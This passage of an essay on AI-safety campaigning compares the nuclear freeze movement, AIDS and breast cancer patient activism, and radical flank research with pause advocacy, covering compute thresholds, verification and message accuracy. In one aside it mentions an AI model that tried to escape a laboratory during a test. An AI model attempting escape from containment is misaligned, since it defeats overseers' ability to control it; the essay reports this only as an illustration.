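In March 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, introduced a freeze resolution. Forsberg wanted an immediate freeze, but the resolution asked the United States and the Soviet Union to "decide when and how" to achieve one, and it had no legal force.

The softer wording attracted people who doubted that anyone could negotiate a complete freeze. National Academies reports that some arms-control specialists endorsed it only to push Reagan into talks, while others had various partial freezes in mind. Over nine months of argument, "freeze" came to cover several policies, and no authoritative text specified which one was meant.

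The House rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982 and passed one by 278 to 149 in May 1983. By then opponents had added many amendments. One would end the freeze if the two countries did not also agree on reductions within a set time. Another protected a vigorous program of research on American weapons. The resolution also covered air defenses, which Forsberg had left out to keep the proposal simple. Both sides claimed victory. Later that month Congress approved money for the MX, a new ten-warhead missile of the kind the freeze was supposed to stop.

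Meanwhile, in March 1983, Reagan had offered the public another way to feel safe by announcing the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a shield against missiles. Some of his allies had recommended such a shield partly as an answer to the freeze. In October the Senate voted 58 to 40 to set the freeze proposal aside.

At a national conference in December 1983, the campaign's representatives then changed its demand. They decided to press Congress to cut off money for testing warheads and for testing and deploying new missiles, provided the Soviet Union stopped as well. This version was precise and would have had legal force, but it had fewer supporters in Congress because nobody could vote for both it and the MX missile. The loss of support was smaller than it seemed, since legislators who voted for the MX had been giving the freeze little practical help.

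In 1984 the Democrats put a nuclear freeze in their platform, and Reagan won re-election easily. News coverage of the freeze had already dropped, and Americans had become more suspicious of the Soviet Union after it shot down a Korean airliner. The freeze campaign merged with an older peace group in 1987.

### Whether the freeze changed Reagan's policy

Reagan's officials took the campaign seriously. Maar found an April 1982 memo in which the national security adviser suggested that the freeze might be the administration's most important national security issue. Another aide argued that officials should adopt the word "freeze" to co-opt part of the movement. On April 17 Reagan said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and he kept repeating the line. But his staff were planning to borrow the movement's language, so the change in what he said is weak evidence that his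 policy changed.

There is better evidence about timing. Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, concludes that Reagan's officials had meant to finish a large buildup before negotiating, and that the movement made them start earlier. Talks on long-range weapons opened in June 1982, three months after Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution. Knopf's *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (1998) also found, in a statistical analysis of the Cold War, that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek such talks. However, the analysis had only a few waves of protest to count, and alarming new weapons may have caused both the protests and the talks. Knopf also took part in the freeze movement, but he found that protesters had little influence on the details once negotiations were under way, and the freeze itself never became policy.

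Wittner gives the movement much more credit. His best evidence is that Reagan told his secretary of state in the fall of 1983 that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. The "if" suggests that public pressure was on Reagan's mind. Other historians think he had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons all along. Both accounts can be true, and Knopf suggests that the movement brought out a dislike of nuclear weapons that Reagan already had.

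The two governments stopped testing and building new weapons around the early 1990s, but the end of the Cold War and the collapse of the Soviet Union gave them much stronger reasons to stop than the campaign did. Wittner therefore overstates the campaign's success when he writes that it had secured its objectives by then.

In *How to Save the World*, Meyer takes a position between the two. He thinks the movement pushed Reagan back to arms control, and that this later helped Mikhail Gorbachev continue his reforms. But the return to negotiations also made it harder to keep people marching, because the government now seemed to be dealing with the problem. In *Institutionalizing Dissent*, Meyer (1993) attributes part of the movement's decline to the American political system, which gives protesters many easy ways to take part and so divides and absorbs them.

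European protesters had more success with the content of policy. Their banners read "No cruise, no Pershing, no SS-20", naming the American and Soviet medium-range missiles they opposed. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the American missiles if the Soviet Union gave up its own. According to a History News Network article, the State Department official Richard Burt told the activist Mary Kaldor that evening that the idea had come from the banners. Most observers thought the administration expected a refusal. But Gorbachev eventually accepted, and Reagan would have found it awkward to reject his own proposal. The treaty of 1987 eliminated the whole class of weapons. The European demand was as simple as the freeze, but it named the weapons, so politicians had less room to reinterpret it.

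### The argument that AI safety demands change too fast

Leicht thinks a movement for AI safety would have more trouble than this. The most useful policy keeps changing, he argues, because it depends on things like how good Chinese models are and which stage of training improves a model most. People in a movement judge its success by its specific demands, so arguments over a new demand can split them. An AI safety movement also has no visible measure of success, because nobody can observe the risk of an AI catastrophe going down. Road-safety campaigners, by contrast, can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits and check each step against the number of deaths.

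One of Leicht's examples is a limit on training at 10^25 operations, or ten trillion trillion individual additions or multiplications. He wrote in 2025 that a movement built around such a limit would already be unworkable.

The evidence since then mostly supports him. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, often far fewer. Biden's 2023 executive order had set its reporting threshold at 10^26, so it would not have required reports on most of those models even if it had survived unchanged. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called this very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. A reply pointed out that Anthropic had said only "most", so the strongest models may have used more,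 and a threshold of 10^26 might still catch a few of them.

A computing threshold can quickly go out of date. Suppose that each year developers need only a third as much computing power to train a model of the same ability. (This rate is a guess, for illustration.) After t years, a model that once took 10^26 operations to train would take 10^26/3^t. The freeze campaign needed about three years to get from Forsberg's paper to a vote in the House. In that time, the number of operations required would fall 27-fold, to about 4 × 10^24. A movement that had spent those years demanding a limit of 10^26 would win a law that no longer covered the models it was meant to restrict.

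Training methods have changed too. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, found that the best scores on the group's capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with greater use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, when the model learns to predict text, so a limit that counts only pretraining would not cover it.

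AI companies haven't settled on a measure either. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf but warned that loss has drawbacks as a limit. Reinforcement learning does not affect pretraining loss, for example, so a company could presumably use it to make its models much more capable without crossing the limit.

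Leicht's argument about visible measures is weaker. Freeze campaigners could not observe the risk of nuclear war either, but they had substitutes, such as the number of warheads and tests. AI campaigners are beginning to get substitutes too. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research AI itself performs, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators check its figures. These figures describe the pace of development and the quality of supervision, so they could improve while the danger grew. Warhead counts had the same limitation, since a smaller arsenal of more accurate missiles could have made war more likely.

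Campaigners who lack such figures may celebrate the wrong things. Leicht warns that a company's decision to keep a powerful model to itself can look like a victory but still be harmful. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes three models that Anthropic built between August and November 2026 and has not released. The latest scored well above Anthropic's best public model, so people who judged progress by public releases would have missed the improvement.

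### A simple goal and a detailed law

PauseAI's supporters can reply that their demand contains no number. "Pause" means stopping at whatever level AI has reached when the pause begins, just as "freeze" meant stopping at current levels of weapons, so the demand doesn't need to change when a new model comes out. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that a pause is already popular with the American public. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, thinks climate campaigners could disagree about almost everything else because they shared the goal of slowing and reversing global warming. She isn't sure that the many groups worried about AI could agree on a single goal.

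This reply answers Leicht's point about changing demands, at least for protesters. A law still has to define what developers must stop doing. For example, it has to say whether giving an existing model more reinforcement learning training counts as making a new one, and whether a company may keep using its present models to design better chips. Experts could answer such questions in the law and revise the answers later, while the movement keeps its simple goal. The EU's AI Act already allows this kind of revision. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries the largest risks, but the European Commission can change that threshold without a new law. Biden's order also let officials update its threshold.

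The history of nuclear arms control offers some support for this arrangement. In the 1950s, people protesting fallout wanted nuclear tests to end. Knopf found that they made a test ban the priority for President Eisenhower, who had preferred other ideas. Governments and their scientific advisers then worked out the terms. But the 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests, and Meyer notes that the number of tests increased after it. Fallout in the air and the protests both diminished, while the arms race continued.

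Movements therefore take a risk when they leave the details to others. The House resolution of 1983 is the best evidence for another of Leicht's worries, that politicians can answer a vague demand with a measure that does little. Most members of the public had no reason to study its amendments. The vote on the MX was much easier to judge, and the campaign's leaders were sensible to turn to votes on funding, though they did so late. A pause campaign could help its members judge a bill, even if they couldn't draft one themselves, by naming in advance the few provisions it must contain, such as a halt to new training runs above a limit that experts can lower.

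Leicht's own example of a successful movement, the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, won in 2016 with a single demand that meant different things to different voters. Politicians then spent three and a half years fighting over the terms. Not specifying the terms probably helped the campaign win, but it gave voters little control over what they got.

### Comparing the freeze with a pause

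Verification was the most technical part of the dispute over the freeze. Supporters argued that a complete halt would be easier to check than a partial one, because any sign of production would be a violation and inspectors wouldn't have to check output against a quota. The plants that made nuclear material were large and well known, and spy satellites could watch them. Reagan's officials replied that even intrusive inspections couldn't reliably detect the assembly of warheads. Some specialists who had supported earlier treaties shared part of this concern, especially about aircraft and cruise missiles that could carry either nuclear or conventional weapons.

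A pause on AI has some of the same advantages. Large data centers need a great deal of electricity and are hard to hide, and a ban on all large training runs is simpler than a quota. But companies can use nearly every advanced AI chip both to train new models and to run existing ones, so an inspector would have to know how a company was using its chips. Efficiency gains make inspection harder, because they allow dangerous training runs in smaller data centers that nobody is watching.

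Cheating would probably also matter more under an AI pause than under a nuclear freeze. Each superpower had 20,000 to 30,000 warheads, so a few dozen secret ones would hardly have changed the balance. A single secret model, far better than all the others and able to help build its successor, might change it a great deal. A pause therefore needs stricter verification than the freeze did, and campaigners can't simply repeat the freeze supporters' assurance that small violations would be harmless.

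Opponents of the freeze relied on fear of the Soviet Union. Reagan said the Soviets were ahead in nuclear weapons and that a freeze would lock in their lead. He also claimed that foreign agents had helped start the movement, although the FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union controlled it. Forsberg had prepared for the main objection by making the freeze bilateral, and the Soviet government endorsed a freeze at the United Nations in October 1983. Supporters of an American AI pause face the same objection about China and need a similar answer, because a pause in one country has the weakness Forsberg saw in the peace groups' original demand.

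Pause campaigners also face companies that partly agree with them. OpenAI and Anthropic now discuss limits in public, which no maker of nuclear missiles did. Their proposals could make a pause easier to negotiate, since the companies know better than anyone what to measure. But the proposals could also persuade people that someone is handling the problem before any company has slowed down. Meyer attributes a similar effect to Reagan's return to arms control.

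The largest difference between the nuclear freeze and an AI pause is time. Forsberg's strategy covered four years, and the first treaty to eliminate a class of nuclear weapons came seven years after her paper. Joseph Miller of PauseAI's British branch draws hope from the campaign against the slave trade, which took two decades to win a ban. Freeze supporters could tolerate some delay, because the existing missiles and bombers would change slowly and a late freeze would still have stopped the next generation. Seven years before 2026, one of the best-known language models was GPT-2, which often became incoherent within a page. A pause that took another seven years to win would leave in place AI far more capable than the systems its supporters want to stop today.

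## How open organizations keep their claims accurate

A campaign that may last for years needs many people to explain its demand, and in an open organization some of them will be new. One might tell a legislator's aide that an AI model escaped from a laboratory, when it had only tried to during a test. The aide may then doubt the organization's other claims, and perhaps those of AI safety researchers too, which is the damage Leicht fears. Fellowships reduce this risk by choosing people carefully before training them, while an organization that admits almost anyone has to deal with it after people join.

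Two American patients' campaigns of the 1980s and 1990s had the same difficulty, because both relied on people with no medical training to push for faster access to new treatments. AIDS activists improved the way researchers test drugs, while women with breast cancer won access to a harsh treatment that turned out to be no better than the standard one.

### How AIDS activists learned trial design

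ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, began in New York in 1987 as a protest group that anyone could join. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) traces how some ACT UP members came to argue with medical researchers on equal terms. Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film and wrote scripts for a film company, stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand. The list grew into a fifty-page glossary for ACT UP's members. Other activists started with a trial that was recruiting patients and worked backward to how the drug acted, how the virus reproduced, and which officials made the decisions. Brenda Lein, in San Francisco, took home a foot-high stack of papers about a single drug and read it about ten times before it made sense.

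The activists made mistakes at first. Douglas Richman, a virologist, recalled that he would have punished a medical student for the inaccuracies in Harrington's first talk to the government's trial researchers. He later saw Harrington as an important contributor. Listeners like Richman probably taught the activists as much as the glossary did, because they could correct a confident speaker's mistakes.

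The activists objected mainly to the rules about who could enter a trial. Researchers wanted participants to be as alike as possible, so they turned away people who had taken certain other drugs. Terry Sutton had an infection that threatened his sight, but he could not join a trial because he had already tried another treatment for it. Activists argued that such rules also spoiled the data, since desperate patients lied to get in or secretly took other medicines. Some experts already agreed. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, a professor of medicine at Yale, had contrasted "fastidious" trials with "pragmatic" ones, which allow for the untidiness of ordinary practice. With the support of some statisticians and ethicists, the activists won broader entry rules, more varied participants and permission for them to take other medicines.

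Members also knew things that researchers had overlooked. *Impure Science* (Epstein, 1996) describes Jonathan Wadleigh, a member of ACT UP in Boston who had hemophilia. He noticed that trials routinely excluded people with raised liver enzymes, which shut out many people with hemophilia. Women in ACT UP argued that the official definition of AIDS, based largely on gay men's illnesses, left out conditions that only women get, and they eventually got it changed. A group that selected members for scientific ability might not have included any of these people.

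The activists also changed who could get a drug before it was approved. Jim Eigo and others in New York proposed a "parallel track", in which patients who couldn't join a trial would receive the drug free while the trial continued. Anthony Fauci, who headed the government institute responsible for AIDS trials, adopted the idea in June 1989. He had worried that nobody would enter a trial if the drug were available elsewhere. In May 1990 a thousand people demonstrated at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and activists later gained seats on the committees that decided which trials the government would fund.

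### The mistake about AZT

AZT was the first approved AIDS drug, and until August 1989 doctors gave it mainly to people who were already ill. That month, officials stopped a trial in people who had the virus but no symptoms, because the drug seemed to be working. Among about 1,500 participants split equally into three groups, 33 people on a placebo had developed AIDS, compared with 11 on a low dose of AZT and 14 on a high dose. In March 1990 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) extended its approval to people without symptoms, which increased the drug's potential market more than tenfold. Project Inform, a San Francisco patients' group, wrote that the news should put an end to the arguments of AZT's opponents.

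But participants had spent an average of only 55 weeks in the trial. In April 1993 British and French researchers published the first results of Concorde, a study that followed 1,749 people for about three years. After three years, 92 percent of those who took AZT immediately were alive, compared with 93 percent of those assigned to wait until they had symptoms. The comparison was imperfect, because 282 of the 872 people assigned to wait had started AZT early and the dose was twice what had become normal. Still, American researchers who followed up the participants in their own trial also found that early treatment did not lengthen life.

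Credentialed experts were at least as responsible for this mistake as activists. An FDA advisory committee had voted unanimously for wider use, and an editorial in the New England Journal of Medicine had declared that the time for early treatment "has come". British experts were more cautious, and The Lancet advised doctors to be careful about changing their practice. In a 1992 survey of 448 American doctors, most followed the official guidelines. The activists at Project Inform understood trials well, but they had put their hopes in early treatment, and AZT was the only approved drug that offered it.

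Some activists became stricter about evidence afterward. In June 1993 Margaret Fischl presented a trial of AZT combined with a second drug, ddC. Among patients taking AZT alone, 42 percent became seriously ill or died, compared with 43 percent on ddC alone and 39 percent on both. The differences were small enough to be due to chance. Fischl emphasized that the combination seemed to help patients whose immune systems were healthier at the start. Members of the Treatment Action Group (TAG), which Harrington had helped to found, objected that a researcher can make almost any failed trial look successful by searching for a group that did well. Fischl's team answered that it had chosen the groups before seeing the main results. But the patients had not been assigned to treatments within those groups, and Susan Ellenberg, former chief statistician for the government's AIDS trials, praised TAG's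 suspicion. Officials withdrew a press release featuring Fischl's interpretation and issued a more sober one.

By 1994 TAG was questioning the fast approvals that its members had once demanded. It argued that companies had learned to produce more drugs resembling AZT and then neglect the follow-up studies. For the next class of drugs, protease inhibitors, it wanted trials with up to 5,000 people. It criticized Hoffmann-La Roche for seeking approval based on one 24-week study. Project Inform and many other groups defended fast approval.

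TAG was right that the evidence was weak, but its opponents had a good case too. From 1996, combinations that included protease inhibitors sharply reduced AIDS deaths in rich countries. The blood test for the amount of virus, which TAG had considered an unproven measure of a drug's benefit, became the usual way to check that treatment was working. Delaying approval until very large trials had finished would probably have caused more deaths, although TAG also wanted Roche to supply its drug to patients outside the trials.

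### Why the specialists left ACT UP

TAG began as a breakaway group from ACT UP. By 1990, the ACT UP members who understood clinical trials had grown apart from the rest. Epstein, borrowing another researcher's terms, calls the two groups "lay expert" and "lay lay" activists. One member remembered meetings at which a few people exchanged acronyms and complained of overwork while 20 or 30 others sat silently at the back.

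The groups also wanted different things. Most of the specialists were white men, many of them with HIV, and they wanted effective drugs as soon as possible. Many women and people of color wanted ACT UP to confront unequal health care as well, and they had much less access to officials. Some women in the New York chapter proposed halting meetings with the government for six months. Harrington was astonished, because activists had spent years demanding those meetings. In 1992 he and other leading members of ACT UP's treatment committee formed TAG as a smaller and more exclusive organization. One of them, David Barr, recalled that ACT UP had been running a participatory democracy with 900 people in the room, which he thought nobody could keep up forever.

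The new group could do work that would have been hard to organize in such a meeting. Harrington and Gregg Gonsalves read every AIDS research grant the NIH had made, and Senator Edward Kennedy based a plan to reorganize the research on their 1992 report. But TAG also lost some contact with patients. Lein, who answered a telephone hotline at Project Inform, thought this explained why TAG's members had become so cautious. The members replied that many of them had HIV themselves.

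ACT UP's remaining members were not always wrong when they disagreed with specialists, but some of their claims turned out to be mistaken. Members of the New York women's caucus had attacked a planned trial of AZT in pregnant women as "bad science". In 1994 the trial showed that the drug cut the share of babies born with HIV from more than a quarter to 8 percent. The members had also objected that researchers seemed to put fetuses before women, and that ethical objection did not depend on the result. In San Francisco, the chapter's treatment specialists left after a similar quarrel, and by the late 1990s the chapter was denying that HIV causes AIDS.

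### The campaign for bone marrow transplants

In the late 1980s some American oncologists began treating breast cancer with chemotherapy doses high enough to destroy a patient's bone marrow. They removed some marrow beforehand and put it back afterward. Testing Treatments' *Bone marrow transplantation* explains that a version of this procedure worked for blood cancers because the cancer was in the marrow that doctors replaced. Breast cancer starts elsewhere, so the treatment depended on the untested idea that extreme doses would kill more of the tumor. Up to five in every 100 patients died from the treatment.

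The early results looked excellent. *High dose chemotherapy breast cancer evolving data* reports that four years after a transplant, 60 to 65 percent of women with high-risk early cancer were alive and their cancer had not progressed. But these women had to be fairly healthy to have the treatment, so they might have done equally well with standard chemotherapy. Only a randomized trial, which assigns patients to treatments by chance, could settle the question.

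Health insurers called the treatment experimental and refused to pay. Newspapers reported that companies were denying young mothers their last hope, and women began to sue. In 1993 a California jury awarded $89 million to the family of Nelene Fox, whose insurer had refused to cover a transplant. Governments then began to require coverage. The social scientist Richard Rettig later investigated the episode with three colleagues. *False hope* (Rettig, 2007) describes how the treatment spread before anyone had evaluated it carefully. In an interview (*The breast cancer HDCT/transplant debacle*, Oncology NEWS International), Rettig points out that oncologists had endorsed the treatment well before the evidence was in. The women who demanded transplants were often repeating what their doctors had told them.

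About 30,000 women had the treatment. Since they could get it without entering a trial, the trials struggled to find participants. Testing Treatments reports that researchers expected to recruit about 1,000 women for two studies in three years, but it took seven. A thousand is only one-thirtieth of the number of women who had transplants. By the end of the 1990s, four trials had found no benefit over standard chemotherapy. Two others had reported a benefit, but audits found both to be fraudulent. A 2004 systematic review found no convincing evidence that the treatment helped breast cancer patients in general. If five in 100 patients died from the treatment throughout the years it was used, it killed about 1,500 women.

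The organized patients' movement was more careful than one would guess from the lawsuits. More than 180 groups formed the National Breast Cancer Coalition in 1991, partly inspired by ACT UP, and in 1995 the coalition began teaching its advocates the science of the disease. In April 1999, California Healthline's *BREAST CANCER* collected reactions to the first large transplant trials. The coalition's president, Fran Visco, advised women not to try transplants. The president of the American oncologists' society doubted that the benefit could be enormous but was encouraged by the one positive study, which later turned out to be one of the frauds.

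### Why one campaign corrected itself

Training was part of the difference between the two campaigns, but AIDS activists also had more reason to change their minds. They stayed involved for years, saw drugs they had fought for disappoint, and heard about it from friends who were taking them. A woman suing her insurer needed a single decision quickly. She faced opposing experts in court, where her lawyer's job was to defeat them. Harrington met experts who disagreed with him at committee meetings and had to work with them again the next month.

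The two campaigns also sought access in different ways. The parallel track was for people who could not join a trial, so researchers still had participants. Insurance coverage for transplants let every eligible woman get one without joining a trial. Activists who want both early access and reliable evidence have to protect the trials, and hardly anyone in the transplant campaign had that job. Hospitals had little reason to do it, because transplants earned them a great deal of money.

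This comparison involves only two diseases, and breast cancer trials needed longer to show a result. It also gives no reason to think that credentials alone would have prevented the mistakes, since oncologists promoted the transplants and a professional researcher committed the fraud. AI experts make mistakes too. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within about five years. Ten years later hospitals were still hiring them. A volunteer who accurately repeated this forecast would have been wrong, and a reviewer would probably have approved it because it came from Hinton.

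### Courses and approved messages

AI safety groups train their members much more briefly than ACT UP's specialists trained themselves. PauseAI held a four-day conference in London in June 2025 at which volunteers studied technical AI governance and practiced advocacy. Ben and Severin have also run sessions on its chat server where people rehearse explaining AI risk in mock conversations. PauseAI US chooses its local leaders by application and asks for people who already know something about AI governance and can give five to ten hours a week (*PauseAI US is looking for local group leaders*). This is a mild form of the selection fellowships use, and it applies only to leaders, so the group can stay open to everyone else.

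There is little evidence of what people learn. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, a participant's account of a later conference, praises its lobbying training and calls PauseAI's strategy and messages more reasonable than the writer had expected. That is encouraging, but someone who finds a message reasonable may still be unable to explain it correctly to a skeptical official.

Approved wording requires less of volunteers. ControlAI publishes letter templates and guides to discussing the danger constructively. PauseAI gives its chapters messaging guidance and a set of public positions they may not contradict. Its local groups pass regional press inquiries to their national chapter, which passes important ones to the central communications director. ACT UP's treatment specialists had no such rules and often contradicted other activists in public.

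If an organization's members give 300 interviews a year, and each interview has a 2 percent chance of containing a damaging mistake (both numbers are guesses), the organization should expect about six mistakes a year. Training that halved the risk would reduce this to three, but the chance of a year without any would still be only 5 percent. To raise that chance to 90 percent, members would have to keep the error rate to about one interview in 2,800. Training is unlikely to achieve that, so a large organization also needs a quick way to correct its mistakes.

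When an organization uses approved messages, its central office can correct the wording for everyone at once, but a mistake can also spread more widely. American doctors mostly made the same error on AZT because they followed the same guidelines. Shared wording makes an organization consistent, but its accuracy depends on who checks the wording.

### Expert review

PauseAI has had little money for such checking. In mid-2026 it hoped to hire a policy director to make its demands more rigorous, but only if it could raise about $1 million a year. It had spent less than $600,000 in its first three years. It can ask sympathetic researchers for help, and several have spoken at its events, though they may not have read its leaflets.

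In early 2024, PauseAI US made an error in a press release that a second reader could have caught in minutes by comparing two documents. The group was preparing a protest at OpenAI when the company changed its usage policy, which had restricted military uses of its models. The group made reversing that change one of the protest's demands. In *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, Elmore, who leads the organization, admitted that she had confused the policy with OpenAI's charter, a separate statement of the company's principles, and had used the word "charter" for both in the press release. She knows the subject well, so a beginners' course would not have helped.

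In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Elmore also accuses effective altruists of demanding more rigor to avoid thinking about whether a pause is right. She argues that if they can make her seem incompetent, they can dismiss the whole idea. She also says they stayed away from her protests and then cited the low turnout as a reason to reject her strategy. A mistake in a press release isn't evidence against a pause, but reporters and officials can't examine every argument themselves, so they will use small errors to decide whom to trust, however unfair that is.

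Reviewers can check what a company's policy says, what a bill would require, or what an AI model did in a test, but they cannot check whether AI has a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction, because no study like the Concorde trial will ever measure it. A careful group can still say whose estimate it is and that other experts disagree. AIDS activists had an advantage because most of their disputes were about drugs that researchers could test within a few years.

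Nobody has published a measurement of how accurate AI safety volunteers are. A researcher could make one fairly cheaply by collecting statements from volunteers' letters and interviews, mixing them with statements from professional policy groups, and asking specialists to mark the errors without knowing who had written what. This would test the common assumption that professionals make fewer mistakes. Repeating the study before and after a training course would show whether the course had helped.

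### Conduct rules and removal

PauseAI's *Code of Conduct* asks participants in its events and online spaces to disagree constructively and to criticize ideas rather than people. Its *Safeguarding Protocol* sets out how organizers should prevent and respond to harm, including harm to minors. These rules mainly protect participants from one another, but they may also help accuracy indirectly, since a newcomer who expects ridicule is less likely to point out a mistake.

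PauseAI's *Protesters Code of Conduct* goes further. Protesters promise to obey the law, report violations, and avoid statements that may undermine the movement's message or reputation. Organizers need some rule like this, because reporters may quote anyone in a crowd. But organizers who read the rule strictly could silence a member who has found an error in the message. TAG was useful partly because it embarrassed its allies by questioning fast approval. PauseAI could avoid the problem by stating that members may publicly correct factual errors that organizers have not fixed within a few days.

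As a last resort, open organizations can remove people. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, can suspend anyone who breaks the rules of its mailing lists and chat groups, according to its *Online Community Guidelines* (2024). Staff-run groups can act just as quickly against their spokespeople. Transformer reports that the Center for AI Safety parted with its director of public engagement a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips of his inflammatory remarks surfaced.

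Removal is harder when the person leads an allied organization. PauseAI has withdrawn its endorsement of PauseAI US, but it can't replace that group's leader, Elmore. Readers of *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* disagreed about her conduct. One thought she sometimes condemned people publicly without giving enough reasons. Another expected that once the general public understood what AI researchers were planning, it would react far more angrily than she had. Careful observers can see from the disendorsement that the groups differ, but the two groups still have nearly the same name.

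Open groups have even less control over people who never formally joined. After the April 2026 attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that both groups were facing questions. The suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years.

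## How radical members affect moderate groups

Posting on a public chat server doesn't necessarily make someone a member of a group, but PauseAI still had to answer for the suspect. The effect on a moderate group depends partly on how people connect it with the radical. The group may lose support if people see both as the same kind of activist, or gain support if it seems sensible by comparison.

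Sociologists call both results radical flank effects. The name comes from Herbert Haines, who studied donations made to American civil rights organizations between 1957 and 1970. According to Social Change Lab, he found that white donors gave more to moderate groups such as the NAACP because more radical Black organizations existed, although many people believed there had been a white backlash.

Historical cases like this one rarely show what caused what. Activists may turn to radical tactics because a moderate group is already getting most of the attention, in which case the moderates' success came first. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments designed to avoid this problem.

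### Radical tactics and radical aims

In the second experiment, 1,656 Americans read about an invented climate group. Some read that it held peaceful marches, and others that its members damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The descriptions also varied the group's aim, which was either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within a year. Everyone then read the same description of a second group, which lobbied governments and demonstrated peacefully.

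Support for this moderate group averaged 73.2 out of 100 among people who had read about the stone-throwers and 69.3 among the rest. In the first experiment, with 1,116 people and two animal rights groups, the averages were 5.25 and 5.01 on a seven-point scale. Both differences are small, about 0.14 standard deviations. If one person were picked at random from each set of readers, the one who had read about radical tactics would support the moderates more strongly about 54 percent of the time.

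In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the group using them by 0.95 points, four times the moderates' gain. A radical aim reduced support for the group by 1.93 points, but it did not significantly change support for the moderates in either experiment.

Campaigners often hope that an extreme demand will make a milder one look reasonable, which they call shifting the Overton window. These results offer little support for this hope, although a few minutes of reading can't reproduce the effect of years of public argument. PauseAI pursues a very ambitious aim by lawful means, so it probably does little to make policy groups that ask for model testing look moderate. Stop AI's civil disobedience is more likely to have that effect.

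Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design may have favored the moderates. Participants read about the two groups one after the other, which invites comparison. Nobody told them that the groups were really allies, whereas in politics an opponent would say so.

### A week of motorway protests

In November 2022 Just Stop Oil, a British group that wanted the government to stop licensing new oil and gas projects, disrupted the M25 motorway around London for a week by climbing onto the gantries above it. Social Change Lab knew the dates beforehand, so it had the polling company YouGov survey 1,741 people just before the protests and 1,415 of them again afterward. Ozden and Ostarek published the data in *Just Stop Oil November 2022 Polling* (2023), and Ostarek and others published a journal article on the survey in 2024.

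Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate environmental organization than Just Stop Oil, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. A United Nations climate summit was in the news at the same time, so the rise alone is weak evidence that Just Stop Oil caused it. But people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil increased most also tended to become more favorable to Friends of the Earth. For each additional point of awareness, support rose by 0.09 points and identification with the organization by 0.14.

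Average awareness rose by only 0.21 points, since most people had already heard of Just Stop Oil. At 0.09 points of support per point of awareness, that would raise support by about 0.02 points, a third of the 0.06-point rise in average support. The protests therefore probably increased support for Friends of the Earth slightly, with the rest of the rise due to the summit or something else.

Even the smaller figure is uncertain. In Big Issue, Social Change Lab's director writes that awareness of the protest "made people more likely" to support Friends of the Earth. But people who followed the news closely that week would have heard more about both the protest and the summit, so the summit could explain the added support. Social Change Lab replies that the summit should also have made these people more supportive of climate policies, and it found no such link. This is reasonable, but the survey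 also asked about the two groups together, which may have made the contrast between them seem greater.

The response also depended on the audience. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with slightly lower support for climate policies among people who felt little connection to Friends of the Earth, and slightly higher support among people who felt a strong one, though both trends were weak. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer division in Germany. It used a language model to classify 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments. When coverage of Last Generation, a group known for blocking roads, increased over a 30-day period, news articles became more favorable to the moderate group Fridays for Future. Comments on left-leaning news sites also became more favorable,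 but comments on right-leaning sites became more hostile. Fridays for Future did not benefit over longer periods.

Opponents can encourage this hostility by treating radicals and moderates as one. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) describes how a Conservative minister called the Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil" in 2023. Labour shared the group's demand to end new oil and gas licences, but only 16 percent of the public viewed the group favorably. Public opinion moved against the policy during 2023, mostly among Conservative voters, but it had moved back by February 2025, and Labour kept the policy once in government. In a small survey, only 17 of 250 people could state Just Stop Oil's demand reasonably accurately. Since so few people knew what the group wanted, Berglund and colleagues think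 the Conservative government's arguments about energy security caused the temporary shift.

The Conservative government also cited Just Stop Oil to justify stricter protest laws. The police have used these laws mainly against Just Stop Oil, but moderate groups that want to march have to obey them too. An opinion survey would not measure this kind of harm.

### When the radicals are violent

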